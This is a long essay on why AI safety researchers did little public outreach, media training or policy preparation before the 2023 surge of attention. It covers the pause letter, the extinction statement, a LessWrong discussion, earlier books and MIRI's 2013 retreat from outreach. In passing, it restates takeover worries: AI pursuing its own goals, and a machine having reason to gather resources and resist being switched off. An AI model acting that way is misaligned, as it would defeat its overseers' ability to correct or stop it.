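# Why AI safety researchers did little public outreach or communications preparation before 2023

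## What happened in 2023, and what had the AI safety community failed to prepare?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, especially once the systems are more capable than people. Most people who took up the problem before 2023 did so because they believed that failure could kill everyone. They considered this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Within a few months in spring 2023, their worry reached newspapers, the White House briefing room and the general public. Although a few of them had worked on the problem for twenty years, the community had hardly any trained spokespeople or tested messages, and no agreed set of policy demands.

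### The field before ChatGPT

An essay in the technology publication Reboot outlines, from an outsider's perspective, the fear that AI systems will come to reason better than people, that people will lose the ability to follow what the systems are doing, and that human lives will count for less as the systems pursue their own goals. Some expected this to happen in a fast takeoff, or "foom", in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within days to months. Others expected slower progress. They also disagreed about timelines, which are estimates of how long it will take until AI matches or exceeds human abilities in every area.

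"The AI safety community" here means the researchers, funders and organisers who worked on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Most had links to one of two movements, rationalism or effective altruism. The rationalist movement grew up around the website LessWrong, and its members try to reason more accurately about everything, including AI. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort do the most good.

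The oldest organisation in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. According to MIRI (2024), the founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University studied existential risks of all kinds. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the field's largest funder from the mid-2010s. OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic employed their own safety teams, so part of the community worked inside the companies whose products it worried about.

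### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com Editors' *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). To people in the field, the size of its audience was bigger news than the technology. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, and Yudkowsky regarded that as the big leap and ChatGPT as its commercial version.

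He gave that opinion in *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released on 20 February. The hosts had drawn up an agenda that started with whether ChatGPT was anything to worry about. Yudkowsky told them that ChatGPT was no danger, then explained why he expected a later system to kill everybody and said he saw little that anyone could do to stop it. In an introduction recorded afterwards and printed in Bankless' *Full Transcript*, one host, David Hoffman, explained that they had dropped the agenda because there no longer seemed any point to it. His co-host, Ryan Sean Adams, warned listeners not to go on unless they were ready for an existential crisis. He admitted that he had been "caught flat-footed" and did not know enough to disagree.

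GPT-4 came out on 14 March. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, responded with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March, but press coverage began on 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000. The signatories called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. Developers and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules. The signatories also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. A fuller set of recommendations followed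 on 12 April, two weeks after the press coverage began.

That letter does not contain the word "extinction." Its signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs, and "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace us. Yudkowsky was blunter in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published the same week. He dismissed a six-month pause as far too little and demanded an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Within a few days, the public had heard two different demands from people who shared much of the same worry.

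On 30 March a reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, whether the administration would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. She pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the administration had published the previous October. The reporter then read out the MIRI expert's warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she would agree that this did not sound good. The room laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" the reporter said. In the transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she relies several times on the phrase "a comprehensive process".

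This exchange shows what the community had left undone. The people in the room heard one line, read out for effect, from an argument developed over twenty years, and only the government's spokeswoman had prepared material. Still, they heard it a day after the letter made the news, and the reporter's last question was fair.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The center had gathered and verified the signatures beforehand. More than 350 people signed, according to Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing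 Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

The one-sentence statement, published exactly six months after the release of ChatGPT, makes no demand. In a preamble reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), its organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, and that they hoped a short common statement would make it easier. The LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, describes the same hope in terms of the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can voice in public debate without being dismissed as absurd.

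### The question of July 2023

On 15 July, a pseudonymous reader, Ras1513, posted *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) on LessWrong. It drew 65 comments (LessWrong, 2023). Ras1513 had read the site for at least ten years without posting, and had stayed out of alignment, assuming that top people were working on it. In April 2023, members wrote several posts asking one another how to get better at convincing everybody else. Ras1513 wanted to know why this work had not started ten or fifteen years earlier.

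The list of what was missing is long and something of a jumble. It includes:

- media training and plans for dealing with the press
- accessible material for every level of education and every medium
- a ready reply to each common objection and each foreseeable headline
- policy advocates, with funding and political contacts
- slogans, bumper stickers, art and good tweets

The boldest suggestion came from Ras1513, who argued that twenty years would have been enough to train a generation of people and place them in key policy posts, and that this would probably have been much easier than training alignment researchers. Ras1513 cited as a precedent the Federalist Society, the network of conservative lawyers that has had great influence on American courts. Ras1513 also compared the missing preparation to battle plans that the military would have written in advance and kept in the Pentagon basement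 for such a moment.

Ras1513 was not asking about technical alignment research, and did not want researchers taken off it. The complaint also did not cover outreach to experts in neighbouring fields, where Ras1513 thought the community had clearly made a great effort. Ras1513 did not blame anyone for failing to campaign before the subject was "culturally relevant".

That last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest. Filling government posts with one's own people for two decades is a campaign, even without press conferences, and it is hard to test a public message without showing it to some of the public. Still, taken literally, the question is much narrower than its title. It is why nothing was ready when the time came to speak publicly, granting that there were reasons to keep quiet until then.

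One commenter complained of "massive hindsight bias", since the community could have prepared for many futures that never came. Ras1513 agreed and added a note at the top of the post saying that it sincerely asked why something so obvious afterwards had not been clear before, and was not meant to cast blame. This is a large concession, because somebody drafting a media plan in 2013 could not have known that a chatbot would set off the events of 2023. Two of the three companies whose heads signed the extinction statement did not yet exist, and it might have seemed far-fetched that such people would sign it at all.

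The excuse that nobody could have foreseen the public's interest in AI is weaker for the years just before ChatGPT. When another commenter offered it, Ras1513 asked whether the earlier GPT models had still left two or three years to prepare. That is much less than the ten or twenty years in the original complaint, as Ras1513 acknowledged, but it is plenty of time to train a few people for television.

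The replies also corrected Ras1513's belief that LessWrong and MIRI were the centre of the whole effort. People described their work at FHI, in Washington policy jobs and on introductory websites, much of which a regular reader of LessWrong could easily have missed. Some of the work that had seemed to be missing was therefore happening elsewhere. Ras1513 came away with the impression that LessWrong "was not actually the epicenter", and found this encouraging.

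### Outreach and preparation

People on opposite sides of these arguments often mean different things by "outreach". Mass outreach is communication aimed at the general public through news media, video, books or campaigns, such as Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Elite outreach is aimed at a small number of selected people, such as AI researchers, company founders, donors and officials, and there was a fair amount of it before 2023. MIRI, which has since put policy and communications ahead of research, writes that it used to spend most of its time on alignment research and on outreach to technical audiences who might do relevant work themselves.

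Communications preparation is the work people do before public attention arrives, such as training spokespeople, testing messages, briefing journalists and drafting policy demands. Much of it can go on without the public noticing, which is mainly what Ras1513 missed.

A good argument against one of these activities may not apply to another. Someone in 2015 who feared that talk of superhuman AI would tempt more companies to build it had a reason to stay out of the newspapers, and perhaps to be careful around company founders, but no reason to keep researchers from spending an afternoon practicing interviews. Someone who expected a fast takeoff had more reason to skip both publicity and interview practice, since the public would then have no time to act on what it heard, but could still see every reason to talk to the researchers who might build the AI. A shortage of people counts against all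 three activities, though not equally, because a mass campaign needs a staff, while one or two people who know what they want can write a two-page list of policy demands.

Some of those who replied to Ras1513 agreed that the community should have done more. Others defended its choices as the best use of very few people. One rejected the premise, arguing that public communication since ChatGPT had gone rather well because of twenty years of groundwork. The explanations given there and elsewhere are that the community was too small; that MIRI deliberately gave up most of its public outreach in 2013; that people expected advanced AI to come much later, or too suddenly for public opinion to matter; that they feared publicity would speed up AI development; that they distrusted mass persuasion in principle; that they thought researchers, companies and officials were a better audience; that they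 had no policy to ask for; and that they did not expect the public to listen. Nearly everything in the thread was written from memory, after people had seen how the spring of 2023 went, so a reason someone wrote down in 2013 or 2018 deserves more weight than the same reason recalled in July 2023.

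## How much public outreach was there before 2023, and how many people could have done more?

By 2022, the public could find plenty of material about the danger from AI. At least five books had come out since 2013, Stephen Hawking had put his name to a newspaper article, the BBC had devoted its best-known lecture series to AI, and one YouTube channel covered little else. Earlier outreach included MIRI's annual Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's online novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which drew many young readers towards the field. People had therefore explained the problem to outsiders, but there were hardly any staff who could run a campaign, test a message or deal with the press, so Ras1513 was closer to the truth on that point.

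### Books and newspaper articles

James Barrat, an American author, published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* in October 2013. On 1 May 2014, The Independent ran an article by Stephen Hawking, who was much more famous than Barrat, and three co-authors (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). The co-authors were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The headline began with Hawking's name and didn't mention the other three.

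The four began with *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. If aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would hardly reply "OK, call us when you get here", yet this was more or less how the world was treating AI. They complained that there was little serious research outside a few non-profits, including FHI and MIRI. They ended by saying that everybody should ask what they could do now, but they made no suggestions, so a reader who was convinced would not have known what to do.

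Symons noted in *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?* that the article, which four scientists had written with some care, had received only modest attention although two major publications carried it. He quoted James Hamblin of The Atlantic, who already had "a hundred thousand things" to be concerned about and wondered whether he seriously needed to add a singularity to them. That December, in a BBC interview that touched on the software he used to speak, Hawking said in passing that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The Conversation and many other outlets picked up the remark, and it spread further than the article had.

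Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, published *Superintelligence* between the two, in July 2014, with Oxford University Press. He argues that an AI able to improve itself could soon far exceed human intelligence, and that people would find it very hard to control. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, calls the book both "a dense meditation" and a Times best-seller. The New York Times ranked it seventeenth among best-selling science books for August 2014, which is respectable for a university press book but does not suggest a mass readership.

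The book's reputation came more from its prominent readers. Musk promoted it on Twitter, warning that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it, and it helped shape the thinking of people who went on to found AI companies. Bostrom was travelling abroad nearly every month to speak, including at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Khatchadourian writes that because the two sides argued on blogs and in the popular press, each was caricatured there, with headlines of either doom or a reprieve from it.

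This was in 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT, so the community had already seen what happened when its argument met the newspapers.

Three more books followed between 2017 and 2020. Tegmark published *Life 3.0*, a wide survey of good and bad futures with AI, in August 2017. In *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, Russell argued that researchers were making a mistake by giving machines fixed goals and measuring success by how well the machines achieved them, because people cannot write down everything they care about. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, published *The Precipice* in March 2020, as much of the world was going into lockdown. Ord covers every kind of existential risk, from asteroids to engineered pandemics, and rates AI the largest, but AI takes up only part of the book.

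### Journalism, video and radio

Some of the most accessible explanations came from people who had never worked in the field. Tim Urban, who writes the illustrated blog Wait But Why, learned about the subject by reading and in January 2015 posted a two-part essay on superintelligence that reached a very large online audience. Kelsey Piper, a journalist with a background in effective altruism, joined Vox in 2018 and that December published a long explainer on why some people saw AI as a threat to humanity. She covered AI there for years, and was one of the few sympathetic reporters at a national outlet who knew the AI safety community's arguments well.

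Robert Miles started his YouTube channel on AI safety in 2017, having already appeared on Computerphile, a popular computing channel. He uses jokes and home-made props to explain research problems, such as why a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off. By 2022 he had around 100,000 subscribers, which is a lot for one person covering a technical subject but far fewer than the number of people who watch a television news programme.

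Russell reached the broadest audience of all in December 2021, when he gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series on national radio. Two of his four lectures dealt mainly with weapons and jobs, and the other two with how to keep control of machines more capable than their makers.

Volunteers also ran a reference site, AI Safety Info, which answers common questions about the risk. In the replies to Ras1513, their organiser said they had been working on it for two and a half years, which puts the start around the beginning of 2021. The organiser had also built a directory of training courses and a map of organisations in the field. Ras1513 thought these were great websites but said they did not seem widely known or supported within the community. If so, a reporter on a same-day deadline was unlikely to find them.

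### The conference that kept journalists out

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Musk, Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky and the three founders of DeepMind attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI at the end of that year. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, because they wanted "candid and constructive discussions", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

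The meeting was not secret. The institute later put the programme online, with slides from many of the talks and a group photograph identifying everyone in it. But the ban let company scientists attend a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" and say what they thought without being quoted in the press. The precaution is understandable given how the press had covered the subject the year before. It also shows that these scientists were the people the organisers most wanted to persuade. The organisers held a second conference in 2017, at Asilomar in California. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) describes its purpose in similar terms, saying that eminent researchers, some of them public sceptics, heard other eminent people call for "breaking the taboo" on safety research and heard the audience applaud.

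The Puerto Rico conference did produce a public open letter, released about a week later. It was a mild document whose signatories asked for more research into making AI reliable and beneficial. Musk followed it within days with $10 million for grants. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, complained that within a day the media had called the letter "apocalyptic" and "warning of a robot uprising". Many journalists, he wrote, seemed unable to produce an article on AI without a picture of a robot with a gun. Perhaps no press officer could have prevented those headlines. Still, the incident was an early lesson in how a careful statement can be misreported when nobody briefs reporters on it, and Musk's money went into research.

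Tegmark's essay also answers seven common objections, mostly in a sentence or two each. Ras1513 thought no such set of short replies had ever existed. One objection is that machines cannot control humans, and Tegmark replies that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. Another is that AI is not malevolent, and he replies that people do not hate ants either, but would flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. A guest on a television programme in 2023 could have used most of these replies unchanged. But Tegmark had written them for Edge, a website where scientists and intellectuals answered an annual question, and nobody had the job of updating such a list, testing it on strangers or giving it to a spokesperson.

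### One film and one small observatory

The closest thing to a modern publicity campaign was about a different danger, autonomous weapons. In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find and kill people, including politicians and students. They showed it at a United Nations meeting on weapons in Geneva, and it drew more than two million views online. The film had nearly everything that Ras1513 later found missing: a story anyone could follow, a famous scientist speaking at the end, an occasion, and one clear demand, a ban on weapons that choose and kill people without human control.

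The killer drones in *Slaughterbots* are small, fairly stupid machines that do exactly what their owners want. No one made an equivalent film about AI that escapes human control. That would have been harder, because the filmmakers could base the drones on existing technology, while an intelligence explosion has no precedent. *Slaughterbots* could also support an existing demand, since campaigners had been calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons for years. Even so, the film shows that as early as 2017 people in this community knew how to make effective mass media and had the contacts to put it in front of diplomats, so a lack of either is no excuse.

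The first organisation set up chiefly to tell the general public about existential risk was the Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch non-profit founded in 2021. It placed articles in newspapers, held events and began to measure whether media coverage changed people's minds. The Center for AI Safety turned to public communication during 2022, and neither organisation had been doing this work for long when ChatGPT appeared.

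Nearly all the rest was individual works. An author finished a book, promoted it for a few months and went back to research. Piper and Miles kept going year after year, but each was one person with a beat to cover or videos to make, and neither could also handle press for everyone else. A book remains available until the public becomes interested, and some did find new readers in 2023, but keeping a spokesperson ready or a set of tested messages current requires paying someone even in years when no journalists call.

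Jan Kulveit, a research fellow at FHI, later guessed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had done more to spread worry about AI than all earlier safety outreach combined. Nobody has measured this, but it is hard to disagree. The outreach may have been weak, or perhaps no amount of talk could have had as much effect as a machine that people could try for themselves.

### How many people there were

The most common excuse for the shortage of outreach is that there was nobody to do it. No one kept a proper census of the field, and estimates of its size have wide margins of error.

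Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism put total spending on AI safety in 2016 at well under $10 million. Probably fewer than a hundred people worked on it full time that year. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million went into reducing catastrophic risk from AI in 2020, and that about 400 people were working directly on the problem in 2022, though it considered anything from 200 to 1,000 plausible. Interpolating between the 2016 and 2022 figures, assuming steady growth, gives between 200 and 250 people in 2020. A reasonable guess for spending in 2022 is around $100 million, but the figure is uncertain because companies do not publish their safety teams' budgets.

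About three-quarters of the 400 did technical research. The other hundred or so did everything else, including research on strategy, government policy and advocacy. Probably no more than a dozen or two spent most of their time addressing the general public. By comparison, perhaps 100,000 people worldwide were doing machine learning research. In early 2023, about seven of the roughly 400 people at OpenAI worked on aligning systems more capable than humans.

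The field was so small that the lack of a mass movement is unsurprising. A national campaign on climate change or gun control employs more people in one office than the whole field had in 2016. But the field's size doesn't explain as well why there was almost no preparation. Five per cent of the field in 2020 would have been ten or twelve people, enough to train spokespeople, keep a file of prepared answers and run a few surveys.

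### "Who has time to work on this"

The best evidence for the staffing explanation is a reply to Ras1513 from a researcher at FHI. The stored copy of the discussion omits the researcher's name, but it was almost certainly Kulveit, because the researcher mentions working on active inference (a theory of how minds predict the world) and helping to run three educational projects, all of which match Kulveit's public profiles.

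According to this account, people at FHI discussed in about 2019 a quarrel they expected between researchers in "AI ethics", who study harms such as biased or unaccountable systems, and researchers in "AI safety". The two groups had begun to dismiss each other, although their concerns were compatible in theory. The commenter guessed that the split had a decent chance of becoming much worse once worries about AI went mainstream, with part of academia opposing talk of extinction in the name of ethics. Someone could have paid for members of each group to attend the other's conferences, or written papers that explained one side's concerns in the other's terms, but no one in the discussion had time to work on this.

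FHI also had an early project on what the commenter calls "robust communication". It was meant to design a system for testing whether a public message about existential risk, or a similarly sensitive topic, would reliably do more good than harm, and to produce simple, shareable pictures of future problems that fitted inside the Overton window. The project went nowhere, again for lack of people. The commenter recalls dozens of topics at FHI that each deserved their own organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's time.

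According to the account, at least one group had foreseen a particular public fight several years ahead and had started message testing, which Ras1513 would find missing in 2023. Hindsight bias is therefore a poor excuse in these two cases. However, the account is a recollection, written in July 2023 by someone defending choices that he and his colleagues had made.

Senior staff were busy with projects such as *The Precipice*, which the commenter still considers clearly the better use of Ord's time because people at the United Nations read it and began to think about AI risk. The commenter was combining research on how AI might learn human values with a summer school on aligned AI, another experimental summer programme, a camp for gifted teenagers and workshops at a rationality training centre, and maintains that all of these were more promising than trying to calm the ethics dispute. That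 may be right, but then "no one had time" means that everyone ranked communication below what they were already doing, including a good deal of teaching. The number of people available does not justify that ranking, which needs a separate defence.

Another commenter in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment* defended the community by asking whether Rohin Shah, Jason Matheny, Miles and Piper could each have done better than they did. Shah finished a PhD, started a widely read newsletter on alignment research in 2018 and joined DeepMind in 2020. Matheny co-chaired the task force behind a US national strategic plan for AI research in 2016, then founded a think tank on technology and security. The commenter thought the only alternative seemed to be for technical researchers, "mostly computer science nerds with no particular talent at talking to people", to write a media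 plan.

This is a convincing defence of those four careers, but an odd argument against outreach, since two of the four people had made outreach their career, apparently with excellent results. If Miles's and Piper's work was among the best uses of anybody's time, a third and fourth communicator would probably have been worth having too.

### Could money have bought communicators?

The argument from lack of staff holds only if communicators had to come from the few hundred people already in the field. Ras1513 had never asked for that. A press officer does not need to prove theorems, and charities regularly hire people from journalism, public relations and political campaigns and teach them the subject. Urban had taught himself enough to explain superintelligence to a huge readership without holding a post in the field.

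Hiring takes money, and by 2021 there was a lot of it. Open Philanthropy had already shown in 2019, with a grant of $55 million to Matheny's think tank, that it would pay to build a large institution outside technical research. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which had made *Slaughterbots*, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than $600 million on paper. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a charitable fund whose managers planned to give away at least $100 million that year across several causes. (FTX collapsed in November, nearly three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the fund collapsed with it.)

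The items on Ras1513's list look cheap compared with these sums. One commenter had begun a non-technical book on AI safety in June 2022 and wished they had started sooner. They thought that a large donor should have spent up to $1 million several years earlier on five to ten accessible books about AI, biological threats and similar dangers, with at least two on each. People could then have discussed the books, given them away and used them as sources for other material. At $1 million for the set, each book would have cost $100,000 to $200,000, or a year or two of a writer's salary. The full $1 million would have been about two per cent of what the field spent in 2020.

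In 2016 the same million would have been more than a tenth of the budget, and a donor might reasonably have refused. So the complaint is much stronger for the last few years before ChatGPT than for the first ten or fifteen. Even with money, finding and training competent people takes time. A newcomer needs months of briefing from somebody who knows the subject, which takes time from the same overstretched researchers, and an employer who cannot judge good publicity will struggle to hire for it. From 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds, so money alone would not have been enough there.

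It is also unclear how willing donors were to fund this work even when they had the money. In July 2023, two months after organising the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety was still short of funds and trying to raise money for a writer. The loss of FTX's fortune explains part of the shortage. But one writer's salary was very small for a field spending tens of millions of dollars a year, and the center had just shown how much a few people working on communication could achieve.

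The organiser of AI Safety Info, who had spent those two and a half years working on public material without much help, thought there was little outreach because the subculture had many more thinkers than doers. In this commenter's view, the thinkers had "very little faith in the wider info-sphere" and sometimes discouraged the doers from trying to reach a broad audience.

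## Why did MIRI cut its public outreach in 2013?

MIRI spent most of its effort on public outreach from 2006 until early 2013, when its leaders decided to do much less of it. They explained their reasons at the time in newsletters, plans and annual reviews, so the record doesn't depend on what people remembered after ChatGPT's release.

### Outreach as a way to find recruits

The most visible part of this work was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology that the institute founded in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. According to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), the summit drew about 1,000 people a year, was covered by TIME and NPR, and was starting to turn a profit. It did little to campaign about extinction. Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risk at the first summit, but the programmes listed in MIRI's *Singularity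 Summit* also include Steven Pinker on the history of violence and talks on electric cars and mice that regenerate.

The rest was mainly Yudkowsky's writing. By April 2009 he had finished the Sequences, a long series of posts on how to reason well, for the blog Overcoming Bias and then for LessWrong. In February 2010 he began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. It ran in instalments until March 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI kept paying his salary while he wrote it.

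In the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director from 2011 to 2015, explained why the institute had paid for a novel about a boy wizard. In the early years, Yudkowsky had argued directly that controlling superhuman AI was important, which mostly attracted people who liked future technology. Muehlhauser wrote that when Yudkowsky gave them even the basic arguments, they tended to answer as if he had asked them to free-associate. Yudkowsky therefore started writing for people who wanted to reason better, hoping that some of them would later be able to follow the argument about AI.

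He had run into inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps of argument between what a listener already believes and the claim being made. To take the danger from AI seriously, a listener has to accept that machines could become far more capable than people, that great intelligence does not guarantee good values, that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and that nobody yet knows how to give it the right goal. Someone who stops at the second step, believing that such an intelligent machine would know better, will find the conclusion absurd however well the speaker puts it. In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous supporter said this happened repeatedly in arguments about strange ideas, with the other person lost "four steps before we got the real questions". Even this donor, who was unusually sympathetic, took four months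 to decide to give money.

Even at the height of its outreach, the institute was mainly looking for recruits and donors. Yudkowsky's books were supposed to reach "new audiences that may contain the technical researchers we need". The 2011 plan also names media targets, including NPR, the technology site Gizmodo and documentary crews, and calls for videos to explain the mission, but it does not mention lawmakers or any policy that the institute wanted. An organisation that needs a dozen good mathematicians can reasonably decide it has reached enough people sooner than one that wants the public to support a law.

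### The sale of the Summit

In 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, offered to buy the Summit. In the middle of that year, the institute provisionally decided to reduce its outreach if the deal went through. Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December. The deal included the Singularity Institute's brand and web address, so the institute renamed itself MIRI a few weeks later. Singularity University planned to widen the conference further to cover energy, medicine and design.

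In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research," referring to the mission of building a movement. After twelve years, he wrote, the community of supporters was large enough to include researchers the institute could hire if it had the money. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a research team, and MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* shows that the payments lasted until about mid-2015. The institute had also handed its reasoning courses to the new Center for Applied Rationality. The institute's media director, Michael Anissimov, left in January 2013.

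MIRI sold the Summit, its biggest single cut in outreach, because it received an outside offer, not because the event had failed. Muehlhauser later wrote that MIRI would have kept running it if nobody had bought it.

MIRI (2013) set out its new strategy in April, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders. It planned to put less effort into public outreach because it was unsure whether *additional* outreach would do much good, and because it thought other people were better placed to do it. FHI, at Oxford, was speaking publicly about AI more often, and a new centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge was starting to do so. MIRI could not match the prestige of either university, and it noted that the Cambridge centre had received press coverage in November 2012, before it had done much.

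Later events supported this second reason. FHI counted more than 1,000 media pieces about its research in 2014, the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser noted that public outreach on MIRI's main concerns had "massively increased" while MIRI's own had declined further, and he gave most of the credit to others. But leaving outreach to others works only if somebody takes over the whole job. Although Bostrom and Hawking could attract attention that MIRI could not, they were not going to train spokespeople or keep a press office.

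MIRI put the effort it had saved into mathematics. One problem it worked on was how an AI that rewrites its own code could trust the new version, given that a formal system of logic generally cannot prove its own reliability. Besides their supposed importance, such problems had the practical attraction that a mathematician could start on one without accepting any step of the argument about AI, or even caring about it. In a sense this was another way around inferential distance, though only for mathematicians. MIRI was delighted when Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on a draft within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

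### The review of 2013

Muehlhauser reviewed the results at the start of 2014. He distinguished direct outreach, which tells people about the danger from AI, from indirect outreach, which teaches them ideas such as effective altruism, careful reasoning or the study of global catastrophes that make the danger easier to understand later. He concluded that indirect outreach had clearly worked better.

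MIRI's direct outreach was small. Its website averaged 28,613 visitors a month, about double its predecessor's average. The newsletter grew from 9,152 subscribers to 10,024 over the year. Staff gave talks to about 40 people at Stanford, 30 at Oxford, 20 at Facebook, 40 and 15 at two smaller technology companies, and 50 at a gathering of effective altruists. About 65 people came to a party for the institute's new name and about 75 to the launch of Barrat's book, most of them close friends of MIRI. Staff had invited several prominent journalists to each event, but neither led to a major story. MIRI staff spent a few days writing two reviews of the book, which together sold at least 80 copies.

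Some donations followed the talk to the effective altruists. Muehlhauser had no specific evidence that the other five had done more than keep existing supporters in touch, and he counted this as some evidence that they had not. He also thought conversations about superhuman AI at networking events had been nearly worthless. Staff had tried explaining the subject in several ways, but he decided the inferential distance was "just too great" with people who did not already know the surrounding ideas.

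The novel looked much better. When people first did something useful for MIRI, such as donating or doing research, Muehlhauser asked how they had first come across it. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* had become the most common answer, followed by the Sequences. MIRI had also given schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperbacks of the novel's opening. These ended in the middle of chapter 17, so Muehlhauser could look for readers who went straight to that chapter online. He guessed there were 100 to 400 a month. The higher guess is hard to believe unless people were sharing copies or coming back repeatedly, because after seven months it would mean more readers than the stated 2,500 copies.

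A survey in the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), however, found that few large donors had come through the novel. Muehlhauser asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had found MIRI. Of about 35 who replied, 21 had come through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong and four through the novel. Perhaps the novel brought in students, who could do research but had little money, while the posts had had more time to reach people with good salaries. Either way, most of these donors had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's writing, mainly his writing about reasoning rather than AI.

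### What the numbers could support

For an organisation that needed donors and researchers, this was fairly good evidence. It matched Yudkowsky's experience in the early years and MIRI's continuing difficulty raising money from people who had not already spent a long time around these ideas. At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time employees, only one of them a researcher. Writing another chapter was probably a better use of Yudkowsky's time than giving another talk at a technology company.

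The evidence against talking to outsiders is much weaker. The talks reached only about 145 people who weren't effective altruists. Even if each listener had a one in a hundred chance of going on to donate or do research, which would be an excellent result for an hour's work, there would be nearly a one in four chance that none of them did. Muehlhauser could also have missed the few who did, particularly as he was writing within months of the talks. He admitted that MIRI had not strongly expected results so soon, and he warned that the data he was still collecting might overturn his conclusions.

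The comparison between the two ways of explaining AI was also unfair because their audiences differed. Someone who reads hundreds of pages of fan fiction about scientific reasoning has chosen to spend many hours with Yudkowsky's ideas, while an engineer at Facebook may have come to a lunchtime talk out of mild curiosity. The novel may have attracted people who would have liked MIRI anyway. Muehlhauser saw this as an advantage because he wanted an audience filtered for its interest in reasoning. Such a filter helps in finding researchers, but it makes the results a poor guide to how a television audience would respond.

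The year's trials also did not include the Summit, the one form of direct outreach that had reached large numbers of people. No Summit took place in 2013, and at the time of the review Singularity University had not scheduled another. About ten of the surveyed donors had found MIRI other than through Yudkowsky's posts and novel, but the published summary does not list those other routes or show how many donors came through the Summit.

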